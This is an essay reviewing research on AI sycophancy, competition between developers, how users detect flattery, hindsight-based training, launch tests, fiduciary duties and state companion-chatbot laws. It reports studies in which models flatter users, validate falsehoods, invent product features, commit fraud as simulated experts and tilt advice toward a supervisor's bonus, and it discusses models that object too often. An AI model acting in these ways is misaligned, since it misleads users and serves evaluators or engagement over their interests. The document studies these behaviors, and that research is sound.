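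Competition can help even when every developer is biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies, each of which favors its maker's drug. If prescribing one company's drug helps that company exactly as much as it hurts its rival, the biases cancel out, and the average of the two companies' goals contains only the patient's interests. The paper proves that when some weighted average of the developers' goals is close to the user's own, competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would.

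In one version of this result, a buyer tests every system on the kinds of tasks she expects to face, then signs a contract with the one that serves her best, much as companies buy software. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the idea to many users with different goals and finds that letting developers tailor their models to each user can help, so tailoring does not always lead to pandering.

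These results are less reassuring if developers share a bias. If every developer gains when its chatbot agrees with users, averaging their goals won't remove the bias toward agreement. Developers may well share this bias. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment tended to favor the side the user was already leaning toward, and it was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models. A buyer who tests for candor can still reward the least biased model, but she can't count on the biases canceling out.

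Extra competition can reduce even user approval. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, adding a third model leads both platforms to adopt it. Average user welfare, measured by how much users like the content, falls from 0.85 to 0.84 because neither platform still offers the model that best served a smaller group.

Seeing what she received doesn't protect a buyer who can't tell whether it was what she needed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates AI experts who know more than their customers, also AI models, about which treatment is right. It reports widespread fraud by models with default or self-interested instructions, even when customers could verify which treatment they had received. Making the experts liable for inadequate treatment eliminated that kind of fraud, and customers then returned to the market.

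### When the manager's interests differ from the company's

A company that can check results well may still reward pandering, because the manager who evaluates an AI system may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether models favor the person they report to. In 5,757 trials, eight models from eight companies recommended how much of a planned investment a fictional company should fund.

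The company's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was either $40,000 above this target or $30,000 below it. Canceling a research program or postponing a marketing campaign would raise income enough to secure the bonus but reduce future revenue. Each model was instructed to be objective and told that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

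When the forecast missed the target, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 3.5% for models reporting to the board and 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. Some increase may be sensible whoever the model reports to, so the best measure of favoritism is the difference between these figures. The difference of 3.8 percentage points between the chief executive and the auditor falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the difference between the chief executive and the other two combined meets it.

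Other results strengthen the case. A shortfall made no detectable difference to recommendations about an equipment purchase that would not affect operating income. In a follow-up with four models, a shortfall increased the recommended cut by 12.2 percentage points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor, but only 4.2 points when it went to another executive. Funding $45,000 of the $75,000 research program would also save just enough to secure the bonus. When the forecast missed the target, 9.7% of the recommendations to the chief executive about this program were between $40,000 and $50,000, compared with 2.2% when the bonus was already safe.

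Five of the models cut significantly more for the chief executive when the bonus was at stake, while OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. The results don't show how common the problem is today, because So and Imas chose the models partly to include both more and less responsive ones, and newer models may behave differently.

The experiment didn't involve competition or test whether the chief executive preferred the biased advice. But if managers renew contracts for systems that help them meet their own targets, competition between developers will favor those systems. A company can reduce the risk by having someone with no stake in the recommendation compare the systems.

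### Which way rivalry pushes

Competition makes it easier for users to leave, so developers gain more from offering the qualities users base their choice on. For example, a candid chatbot competing with a flattering one might win 60% of users who check answers carefully and 45% of everyone else. It would then win 48% of all users if a fifth of them are careful, and 52.5% if half are. Candor attracts more users than flattery only when more than a third of users are careful.

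Flattery's advantage matters more when more users are willing to switch. If a fifth of users are careful, the flattering chatbot leads by four percentage points. That lead amounts to 800 customers if 20,000 users are deciding between the two chatbots, and 8,000 if stronger competition raises the number to 200,000.

The models and experiments suggest different effects in different markets:

| Who chooses, and how | Likely effect of more rivals |
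|---|---|
| Users want accuracy and compare independent sources | Less pandering |
| Buyers test models on their own tasks before signing a contract | Less pandering, if at least one developer offers a candid model |
| Users want accuracy but can judge a chatbot only by whether it agrees with them | More pandering |
| Users enjoy agreement and don't check the answers | More pandering, or little change if chatbots already tailor their answers |
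| A manager chooses, and others bear the cost of bad advice | More pandering to the manager |

The same developer can face several of these conditions at once. Its coding customers may run tests that expose false claims of success, while its users with relationship problems hear only one side of the argument. If it sells the same model to both groups, the coding customers' demand for accuracy may also protect the other users, though less so if the model learns to tell the two groups apart.

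The market so far doesn't show a general race to the bottom. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear upward trend in sycophancy, and the Pander Scores of leading developers' flagship models in conversation range from 1 to 28. Companies competing for many of the same users have therefore released models that pander to very different degrees.

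## Whether users discover bad advice in time

A user who wants candor can leave a flattering chatbot only if she finds out that it flattered her. In the river example, a less competent governor consistently followed unpopular evidence only if the chance of discovery after the popular choice plus the chance after the unpopular choice exceeded about 1.58, out of a maximum of 2. Whether AI users' chances of discovery are that high depends first on what they ask.

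### How soon results arrive

If a chatbot approves faulty code, the program may crash within seconds, and the user can then try the alternative. With a sales forecast, the user may wait six months to find out whether it was right. Someone who asks whether to leave her partner never sees how the other choice would have turned out.

For each task, the table shows roughly the highest chance that a user discovers bad advice before her next renewal, if she recognizes every bad result that appears. It assumes that forecasts and new businesses take six months to show results, and that yearly subscribers ask for advice at random times of year, so half of them see the results before they renew.

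| Task | After the welcome answer | After the unwelcome answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fails at once | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sales forecast, yearly subscription | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whether to open a business, yearly subscription | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Forecast or new business, monthly subscription | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether to end a relationship | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Only the code exceeds 1.58. Late discovery can still cost the developer revenue, because a monthly subscriber who learns after six months that the advice was bad can cancel. But by then she has already paid several times.

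### When users act and regret it

Users can quickly find out whether some personal advice was good, as when a user sends her partner a message that a chatbot wrote. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it had distorted users' beliefs, values or actions. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the words weren't their own. In another group of about 50, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had validated. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most continued to believe the falsehoods.

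Researchers, including some from Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up far less often than average when they had acted on Claude's words against their own values, but more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs. They therefore seem to approve of bad advice until they recognize that it is bad.

The ratings are low partly because the tools often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret. The tools also missed anyone who discovered a mistake later and never mentioned it in the same conversation. Both kinds of case were very rare.

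### Seeing a bad result without blaming the chatbot

Even fast feedback helps only if the user connects the bad result with the advice. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 students who were fairly new to machine learning. Each student debugged two programs, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, and students could check its accuracy after every change. Students had help from a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions on one program and from a chatbot that corrected them on the other.

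Students spent about 47% of their working time relying on unhelpful advice when they used the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% when they used the corrective one. Their programs improved significantly only with the corrective chatbot. Yet half the students noticed no difference between the two, and another five noticed only differences like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Seven (29%) described anything related to sycophancy. On average, students rated the chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, although they felt they had improved more with the corrective one. Some blamed their own questions for the agreeable chatbot's poor answers.

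One student was sure that a program wasn't overfitting, which means learning quirks of its training data instead of general patterns. When the corrective chatbot explained that it was, the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a lower rating for reliability, still believing it had been wrong. So users can disapprove of a candid answer even when they could have tested it in a minute.

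The participants were a small group of novices, and the researchers had built the agreeable chatbot to endorse mistakes. Experienced programmers with good tests would probably do better. But if only 29% of users connected a bad result with the chatbot, the sum for code would fall from 2 to 0.58, far below the level that prevents pandering.

### What ChatGPT users notice

Many people notice sycophancy, and some look for it deliberately. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that OpenAI does not run, written by about 54,000 people between July and December 2025.

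Users mentioned signs of pandering such as praise for an ordinary question and a closing offer of more help. Some users ran tests. One startup founder proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others pretended to be someone else, reworded a question to see whether the answer changed, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini.

Some users who noticed the flattery wrote standing instructions asking for criticism, while others skipped the compliments, switched products or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Some still valued the validation, especially people coping with trauma or isolation. By the researchers' rough word-based count, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behavior and 9.5% was negative.

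The study can't show what share of users detect sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 terms, such as "flattery" and "sycophantic", so they were most likely to find people who had already noticed something. The terms included "letter" and "press", which probably brought in unrelated discussions and made the percentages less meaningful. Reddit users also tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general public.

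Users also notice compliments more easily than a missing warning. Bo and colleagues designed their two chatbots to be similar in tone, and few students could tell them apart. A developer could therefore remove the gushing praise that Reddit users complain about and leave the unwarranted agreement in place.

### When examples fit the user's guess

A user who reasons carefully about a chatbot's answers can still reach wrong conclusions if she misunderstands how the chatbot selects them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) demonstrated this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a game. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, players stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received further examples from a chatbot.

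Suppose a player thinks two rules are equally likely: even numbers that rise by two, or any three even numbers. Suppose also that one in ten random sets of even numbers rises by two. She guesses the narrower rule, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If she takes this as a random example, the probability that her guess is right becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

A second example of the same kind raises her confidence in her guess to 0.99. But if the chatbot chose the examples to fit her guess, it would have offered them whichever rule was true, so they are no evidence for her guess and her confidence should still be 0.5.

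Batista and Griffiths prove that this process makes individuals more confident without bringing the group any closer to the truth. In the example, suppose half the players guess the narrower rule, half guess the broader one, and each gets an example typical of their guess. Confidence in the narrower rule rises to 0.91 for everyone who guessed it. Among those who guessed the broader rule, one in ten happens to see numbers that rise by two and also reaches 0.91, while the rest fall to zero. Average confidence in the narrower rule stays at 0.5, whichever rule is correct.

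The table shows what happened in the experiment. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

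Players with the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and became more confident. The evidence that confirming examples themselves prevent discovery is weaker, because the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could be due to chance. In the random group, 16.1% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fit their guess, but dropout alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in confidence.

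The game took about five minutes, and players had nothing at stake. It also left little room for a chatbot to raise considerations the player had overlooked. Raising such considerations may be how ordinary AI advice moderated people's choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The closest real-world case may be an entrepreneur who asks for examples of lunch businesses like hers and hears only about the ones that survived.

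### Why truthfulness and warnings are not enough

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated much longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiraling" to mean a user's growing confidence in an outlandish belief over many exchanges with a chatbot.

The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of them, choosing each with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of favoring the true claim. In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of these facts at random. In a sycophantic reply, it tells her whatever best supports the claim she just stated, even if that means inventing a fact.

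Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened when the user correctly believed the chatbot was impartial. It happened half the time when every reply was sycophantic. The rate rose even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to present. A randomly chosen fact would favor the false view 40% of the time. If the user states that view and the chatbot can choose between two facts, the chance that at least one favors it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The user assumes each fact was chosen at random, so every fact in favor of the false view multiplies the odds she gives it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Once she is more than about 71% sure of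 the false view, an always-sycophantic chatbot will supply facts in its favor more often than not. Twelve more facts for the view than against it would take her from 50% to over 99% sure.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and knows how it chooses its sycophantic replies, but not how often it gives them. She has to estimate the frequency from the same conversation she is using to find the truth. A long run of agreement might mean the chatbot is flattering her, or it might mean she is right.

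Warned users still ended up badly mistaken more often with a chatbot that could invent facts than with an impartial one when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. From 60% upward, the rate declined because constant agreement revealed the chatbot's sycophancy. A chatbot that had to be truthful misled warned users more often than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because carefully selected truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

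A warning still helps a great deal. By Bayes' rule, at most about one warned user in 99 could ever become 99% sure of the false claim, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible. But Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase matters when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

The simulation uses somewhat arbitrary numbers, but its main patterns reportedly don't depend on them. A more important assumption is that the user learns only from the chatbot. She never asks a friend, looks anything up or sees the results of acting on her belief. The simulation therefore applies better to a private theory about a partner's motives than to a programming problem. Real people also reason less consistently than the simulated user, so a warning might help them less.

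### What repeated use changes

Friends and relatives can provide the outside view that the simulation lacks. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied how affirming chatbots affect people's close relationships.

In one experiment, 592 people had a single conversation about a personal problem with either an affirming chatbot or a neutral one. Afterward, those with the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, which could make them less likely to seek another opinion. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations respectively.

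A longer experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most were assigned a chatbot and asked to have 12 conversations with it about situations where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people, so they could still hear a different view.

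The three-week experiment gave little evidence that people become more skeptical of an affirming chatbot as they get used to it. Participants felt increasingly understood by it. Compared with the neutral group, they found their conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the chatbot's advice. Three weeks may be too short for the consequences of that advice to appear.

### Other ways to find out

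If two chatbots each overlook a flaw in a plan 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a user who asks both will get no warning 36% of the time. If both miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 60%. How the user asks also matters, because an entrepreneur who tells both chatbots that she loves her plan encourages both to agree with her. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues avoids this by asking questions that don't reveal the preferred answer.

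Trying other products doesn't always lead people to the more candid one. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% then chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The researchers had removed validating language from the neutral chatbot, so it was probably less warm than an ordinary product. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence that adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot wins few users.

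Experience with AI offers some protection. In the debugging study, the agreeable chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who often used AI, although they were no more likely to notice its sycophancy. But experience with one kind of task can create misplaced trust in another. A programmer who has seen a chatbot fix hundreds of errors may trust its view of her marriage, even though she hasn't seen how well its marriage advice turns out. She can't rely on her impression of its fairness either, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called an agreeable chatbot objective about as often as a critical one.

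Public testing is the best reason for optimism, because it pools evidence that users can't interpret individually. Suppose half of new businesses fail after candid advice and 60% fail after flattering advice. If an entrepreneur thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be candid or flattering and her business then fails, she should raise her estimate that it is flattering to only about 55%. Researchers who followed 1,000 businesses that received candid advice and 1,000 that received flattering advice would almost certainly detect the difference.

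Tests such as the Pander Score can measure a model's behavior before anyone's business fails. They improve the chance of discovery only for users who hear about the results and care about them, and only for the behavior they cover. One Reddit user learned from public discussion that ChatGPT was flattering its users, but then lost confidence in a project, gave it up, and no longer knew what to believe.

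### The most exposed tasks

Under the election model, pandering should be strongest in one-off personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner or cut off a relative, because the user hears no independent account of the dispute and never sees how the other choice would have turned out. It should also be strong for beliefs that no event will clearly test, such as a theory about a colleague's hidden motives. It should be weaker for business or career decisions, where at least bad encouragement eventually shows in the results.

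Coding is the task least exposed to the pressure to pander when tests cover what matters. A program that runs correctly but contains a security flaw is more like tasks where users discover mistakes slowly, since the flaw may stay hidden for years.

Evidence from Claude is consistent with this ranking. Sharma and colleagues found the greatest potential for distorted beliefs and actions in nontechnical areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found sycophancy most often in relationship advice. But people may also ask for reassurance more often when they discuss relationships, so slow discovery may not be the cause.

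## Ways to loosen the link between approval and behavior

Users usually rate an answer before they can tell whether it was good advice. A developer can make these ratings less misleading by asking people other than the user, balancing the cases it asks about, or waiting until the results of the advice are known. It can also base release decisions on something other than ratings. If a developer does not want to do any of this, independent testers can warn its users and lawmakers can change its obligations.

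### Better-informed raters and balanced cases

Expert raters should help most against informational pandering. An accountant comparing two answers about the entrepreneur's lunch plan can see that the price doesn't cover the ingredients and the courier, so she won't mistake the candid answer for poor analysis. She also has no pride in the plan to protect. But expert ratings cost more than thumbs ratings, and the experts don't know everything that matters, such as how much of her savings the entrepreneur could bear to lose.

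A representative panel makes one group's tastes less likely to decide how the model treats everyone. The Community Alignment votes, which came from annotators in five countries, showed almost no overall preference for unwarranted agreement. But a panel can't correct a misconception that most of its members share.

The share of training cases in which the user is right also matters. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time when the user is right, and the correcting answer 60% of the time when the user is wrong. If users are right in 90% of cases, the agreeing answer wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%, or 58%, of all votes. A reward model that can't distinguish sound claims from unsound ones will learn that agreement is usually better. With equal numbers of right and wrong users, agreement wins exactly half the votes, and the reward model can predict votes better than chance only by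 learning to check the user's claim. Adding too many mistaken users would teach the model that users are usually wrong.

### Asking after the results are in

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out. The advice itself shapes that prediction, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by raising their hopes. If they rate the advice after learning what happened, raising false hopes no longer improves the rating.

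Suppose the entrepreneur would give the encouraging answer 5 out of 5 today and give 4 to the candid one, which recommends a small trial. In hindsight she would still give the candid answer 4, but she would give the encouraging one 5 if the business succeeded and 1 if it failed. If the chance of success is *p*, the encouraging answer's average rating is

5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

Encouraging a weak plan with a 30% chance of success earns an average score of 2.2, far below the candid answer. Encouraging a sound plan with a 90% chance earns 4.6, so encouragement still scores higher there. Rating answers in hindsight can therefore penalize flattery without teaching the model to object to every plan.

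Real results arrive slowly, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice. Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, instead uses an AI model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before judging the answer.

The team tried the method on chatbots that helped people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot can see every product's features and price, but the customer has to ask about the features. The customer then buys one product or nothing.

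Liang and colleagues had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters play the customer, simulate the outcome and choose which of two chatbots gave better service. For each task, they used 10,000 of these choices to train smaller Llama models. They trained some on choices made right after the conversation and others on choices made once the customer knew more about the result, such as whether the product met the requirement.

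The user welfare score was 0 for a customer who bought nothing and −1 for one who bought an unsuitable product. For a customer who bought a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $800 scored 0.8.

Training on immediate judgments raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their average score below zero. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and the score. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the three televisions met the requirement.

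Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
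| Welfare score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots about equally. An A/B test based only on those ratings would have given no reason to prefer the chatbot that served them much better.

The experiment made it easy to judge replies in hindsight, because participants chose questions from a short menu and read pre-generated replies, and the outcome was a plain fact about a product. Training with hindsight had a small effect on sycophancy in general. On a benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate judgments 0.700 and the version trained with hindsight 0.667. The simulated customers were also looking for a product and had no pride at stake. A user who enjoys praise may still rate it highly after her business fails, so hindsight offers less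 protection against taste-based pandering.

The method also depends on the simulator's accuracy. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors give the chatbot no incentive to deceive anyone, because the chatbot's answer doesn't influence those errors. But the errors can still reward bad advice. If the simulator gave the weak lunch plan an 80% chance of success, the encouraging answer would average 4.2 and score higher than the candid one.

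A simulator could, however, show what would have happened if the user had chosen differently, which people rarely find out in real life. Participants who didn't buy anything got no further information about their choice, and an entrepreneur who drops her plan on a chatbot's advice is in much the same position. If a developer also simulated the option the user rejected, the model could get credit for a sound warning that prevented a loss.

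### Rules and tests that can stop a launch

Published rules for model behavior give outsiders a standard to hold the developer to, but the developer still has to apply them. In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Two months later, the company launched the flattering GPT-4o update.

A test that can block a launch is more forceful, and OpenAI has since promised to block launches over bad behavior. The protection depends on how the developer sets the limit. Suppose it rejects any version whose rate of wrongly agreeing with users is more than two percentage points higher than the previous version's. Five updates could then add ten points without failing the test. A fixed ceiling on that rate would prevent this.

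The test also needs enough questions. If a model wrongly agrees about 20% of the time, comparing two versions on 1,000 questions each gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a two-point rise would usually go undetected. With 10,000 questions each, the margin shrinks to about 1.1 points. Even a large test can miss behavior that few users trigger. Standard tests failed to detect the problem in the simulated therapist that learned to exploit 2% of its users.

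The people who run the test need some independence from those responsible for growth. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes that developers separate the teams that handle engagement targets from those that make training and evaluation decisions. He also recommends independent reviews, written reasons for each decision, and clear responsibility for it. Separate teams help little if the more cautious one has no veto, as was the case with the GPT-4o update.

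Outsiders can read a developer's rules and test whether its released models follow them, but they usually can't find out why the company released a particular version. In *AI Sycophancy: Impacts, Harms & Questions* (2025), Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, three former officials of U.S. consumer protection agencies, list the questions they would ask. They want to know who approved each update, which sycophancy tests the company ran beforehand, and whether the executives responsible for safety earn more when users send more messages. They also ask whether companies have A/B tested sycophantic versions against others, and what those tests showed about retention and paid subscriptions.

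Without such answers, an outsider can often show that a model is sycophantic but can rarely show that its developer is pandering, because pandering depends on what the developer knew.

### Models that disagree too much

A launch test that counts only unwarranted agreement gives developers a reason to make their models contrary. Because users are often right, even a small increase in mistaken objections can outweigh a large drop in sycophancy. If 900 of 1,000 users make sound claims, for example, a model has nine times as many chances to object wrongly as to agree wrongly.

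| Version | Agrees with unsound claims | Disputes sound claims | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 58 |
| After | 20 of 100 | 54 of 900 | 74 |

The new version is half as sycophantic but makes more mistakes overall, because it wrongly agrees 20 fewer times and wrongly objects 36 more times. It still serves users better if wrongly agreeing does, on average, more than 1.8 times as much harm as wrongly objecting. That may well be true for business plans, where a needless objection takes an hour to check and needless encouragement can lose someone their savings, but it is less likely for questions about spelling.

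Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader could detect this overcorrection because it also counts strong challenges to valid claims, but the Pander Score would not detect it. Ibrahim and colleagues' retraining experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the models they made colder lost little or no accuracy. But the experiment changed the models' tone rather than training them to resist agreement, and it measured wrong answers to factual questions rather than objections to users who were right.

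A better measurement would use matched cases, such as two plans for a lunch business that are identical except that the price covers costs in only one. Researchers could then count how often a model endorses the unsound plan and how often it objects to the sound one, before and after a developer tries to reduce sycophancy. A developer that reported only the drop in unwarranted agreement would leave out any change in unwarranted criticism.

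User ratings provide a check on models that wrongly contradict users. Voters in Chatbot Arena usually rejected answers that strongly challenged a valid claim. A developer that ignored ratings would escape the pressure to flatter but also lose this warning, which is a reason to combine ratings with other signals instead of discarding them.

### Whose judgment replaces the users'

Insulation also gives more power to whoever makes the decision. Like the judges in Maskin and Tirole's model, an insulated developer makes better decisions than public opinion would only if it mostly shares the public's aims.

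Lange wants developers to protect users from commercial pressure, but he objects to some ways of doing so. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is better for users. The developer expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. Lange argues that the developer still wrongs existing users, even if it is right about what would help them, because they never agreed to let it reshape the assistant around its own idea of their good. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her own ideology guide her choices.

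On this view, developers have wide freedom when they first design a product and less once people rely on it. They may still make changes to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect minors and other people. Lange asks for a stronger justification when a change rests mainly on the developer's own judgment of users' welfare and, where possible, an option that lets users choose. OpenAI offered a similar option when it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

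The objection is more persuasive about tone than about facts. An entrepreneur who asks for a gentle tone knows what she is choosing, but she can't knowingly choose to have a chatbot confirm a pricing error she hasn't noticed. Training the model to point out the error therefore takes no informed choice away from her. Moral and personal questions are harder. A chatbot that pushes back on a user's decision to leave her partner may be applying its developer's ideas about marriage, and no calculation can show whether the user or the developer is right.

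### Published scores and adjustable settings

Independent tests of sycophancy let users make a better-informed choice between models. Candid models can win the larger share of the market if enough users check answers carefully. A published score could also lead people who never check answers to choose candid models, provided they see the score and care about it. Such comparisons are useful when developers differ widely, as they do in the Pander Score.

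A score can also mislead if it affects sales, because developers then have a reason to train for the test. A model could improve on the tested claims while still overpraising business plans. Testers can make training for the test harder by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly.

A general warning that a model flatters users is less effective than a score that helps them choose a different product. Lange points out that users forget warnings or assume that the current conversation is an exception. He concludes that a developer can't make up for flattery by disclosing it, and that the model has to be candid in the conversation itself.

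Adjustable settings let users choose a model's manner, which some say is their right. But a setting can also be a way to pander to users' tastes, since those who enjoy agreement can ask for more of it and the developer can say it only did as they wished. These users may be the ones who most need a second opinion. Even without such a setting, the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests were more likely to agree inappropriately with people who signaled that they didn't want disagreement.

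A developer could let users adjust the tone while holding the model to the same standard of accuracy at every setting. The developer would have to test each setting separately, because training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. It may also help to let users ask for criticism in advance. If the entrepreneur chooses "tell me when I'm wrong" while setting up her account, she decides before she has a plan to defend. She could still switch it off later, but she would have to notice that she was avoiding criticism.

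The default matters most for people who never open the settings. If the default is flattering, a candid option protects only people who already suspect a problem.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, trustees and some financial advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties, which require them to put the client's interests ahead of their own. Lange argues that AI developers owe similar duties to an assistant's long-term users, because the developer controls the assistant's behavior in ways the user can't inspect, and the user comes to rely on the assistant as she shares more about her life. He also argues that by designing the assistant to appear attentive to her interests, the developer has in effect undertaken to serve them. He thinks these duties can apply to a general-purpose chatbot that someone has used for months, as well as to companion apps.

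The duty of loyalty bears most directly on pandering, and Lange applies it differently to different training targets. Training on feedback that tracks users' benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings mislead and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement targets that serve retention or revenue are a conflict of interest from the start.

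A conflict of this kind breaches the duty even if it harms nobody. A trustee who invests a client's money in a venture from which she profits has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. Applied to AI, this would mean that users don't have to prove that flattery harmed them, which they can seldom do. Lange says developers should eliminate the conflict if they can, and otherwise prevent it from affecting their decisions. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity. He thinks prevention is harder for AI developers than for a financial adviser, whose commission is at least separate from her advice, because engagement can be part of what the developer trains the model to achieve.

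A separate duty of care would require developers to look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice. Failing to look would itself be a breach, so even a developer that planned to follow the ratings would have a reason to investigate. A developer that claimed such monitoring was impractical would have to let independent reviewers examine its data and costs and publish their findings. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy. Lange leaves open how to balance the two, but he says a developer may not design a system to keep itself ignorant and then cite privacy as the excuse.

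The proposal has no legal force. Lange acknowledges the objections to earlier plans to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries: the conflict lies in the business model itself, courts would struggle to enforce such duties for so many users, and the label might replace stronger regulation. He responds by limiting the duties to long-term use of AI assistants and presenting them as an addition to regulation. He also warns that companies could adopt a few of his procedures and claim to comply while the conflict remained. Loyalty to users would do little for the rival restaurant in the fake-review example, because the rival isn't the user.

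### Laws on companion chatbots

The laws closest to this problem mostly cover companion chatbots, which keep up an emotional relationship with the user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve U.S. states that had passed such laws by mid-2026 but lists only eleven.

The first state chatbot laws did little about flattery. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), New York's law requires companion services to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to an AI. California's law has similar aims and adds break reminders every three hours for users known to be minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California's law lacks the stronger prohibitions on manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon adopted in 2026. Gluck's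 *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes those two states' laws as a new generation that extends to engagement optimization and design.

Washington State's law, *ESHB 2225*, comes closest to banning flattery. It requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" when the user is a minor. The word "designed" may leave a gap, because a company that picked whichever model version kept teenagers talking longest could end up with excessive praise that nobody had planned. A court would have to decide whether the law covers it.

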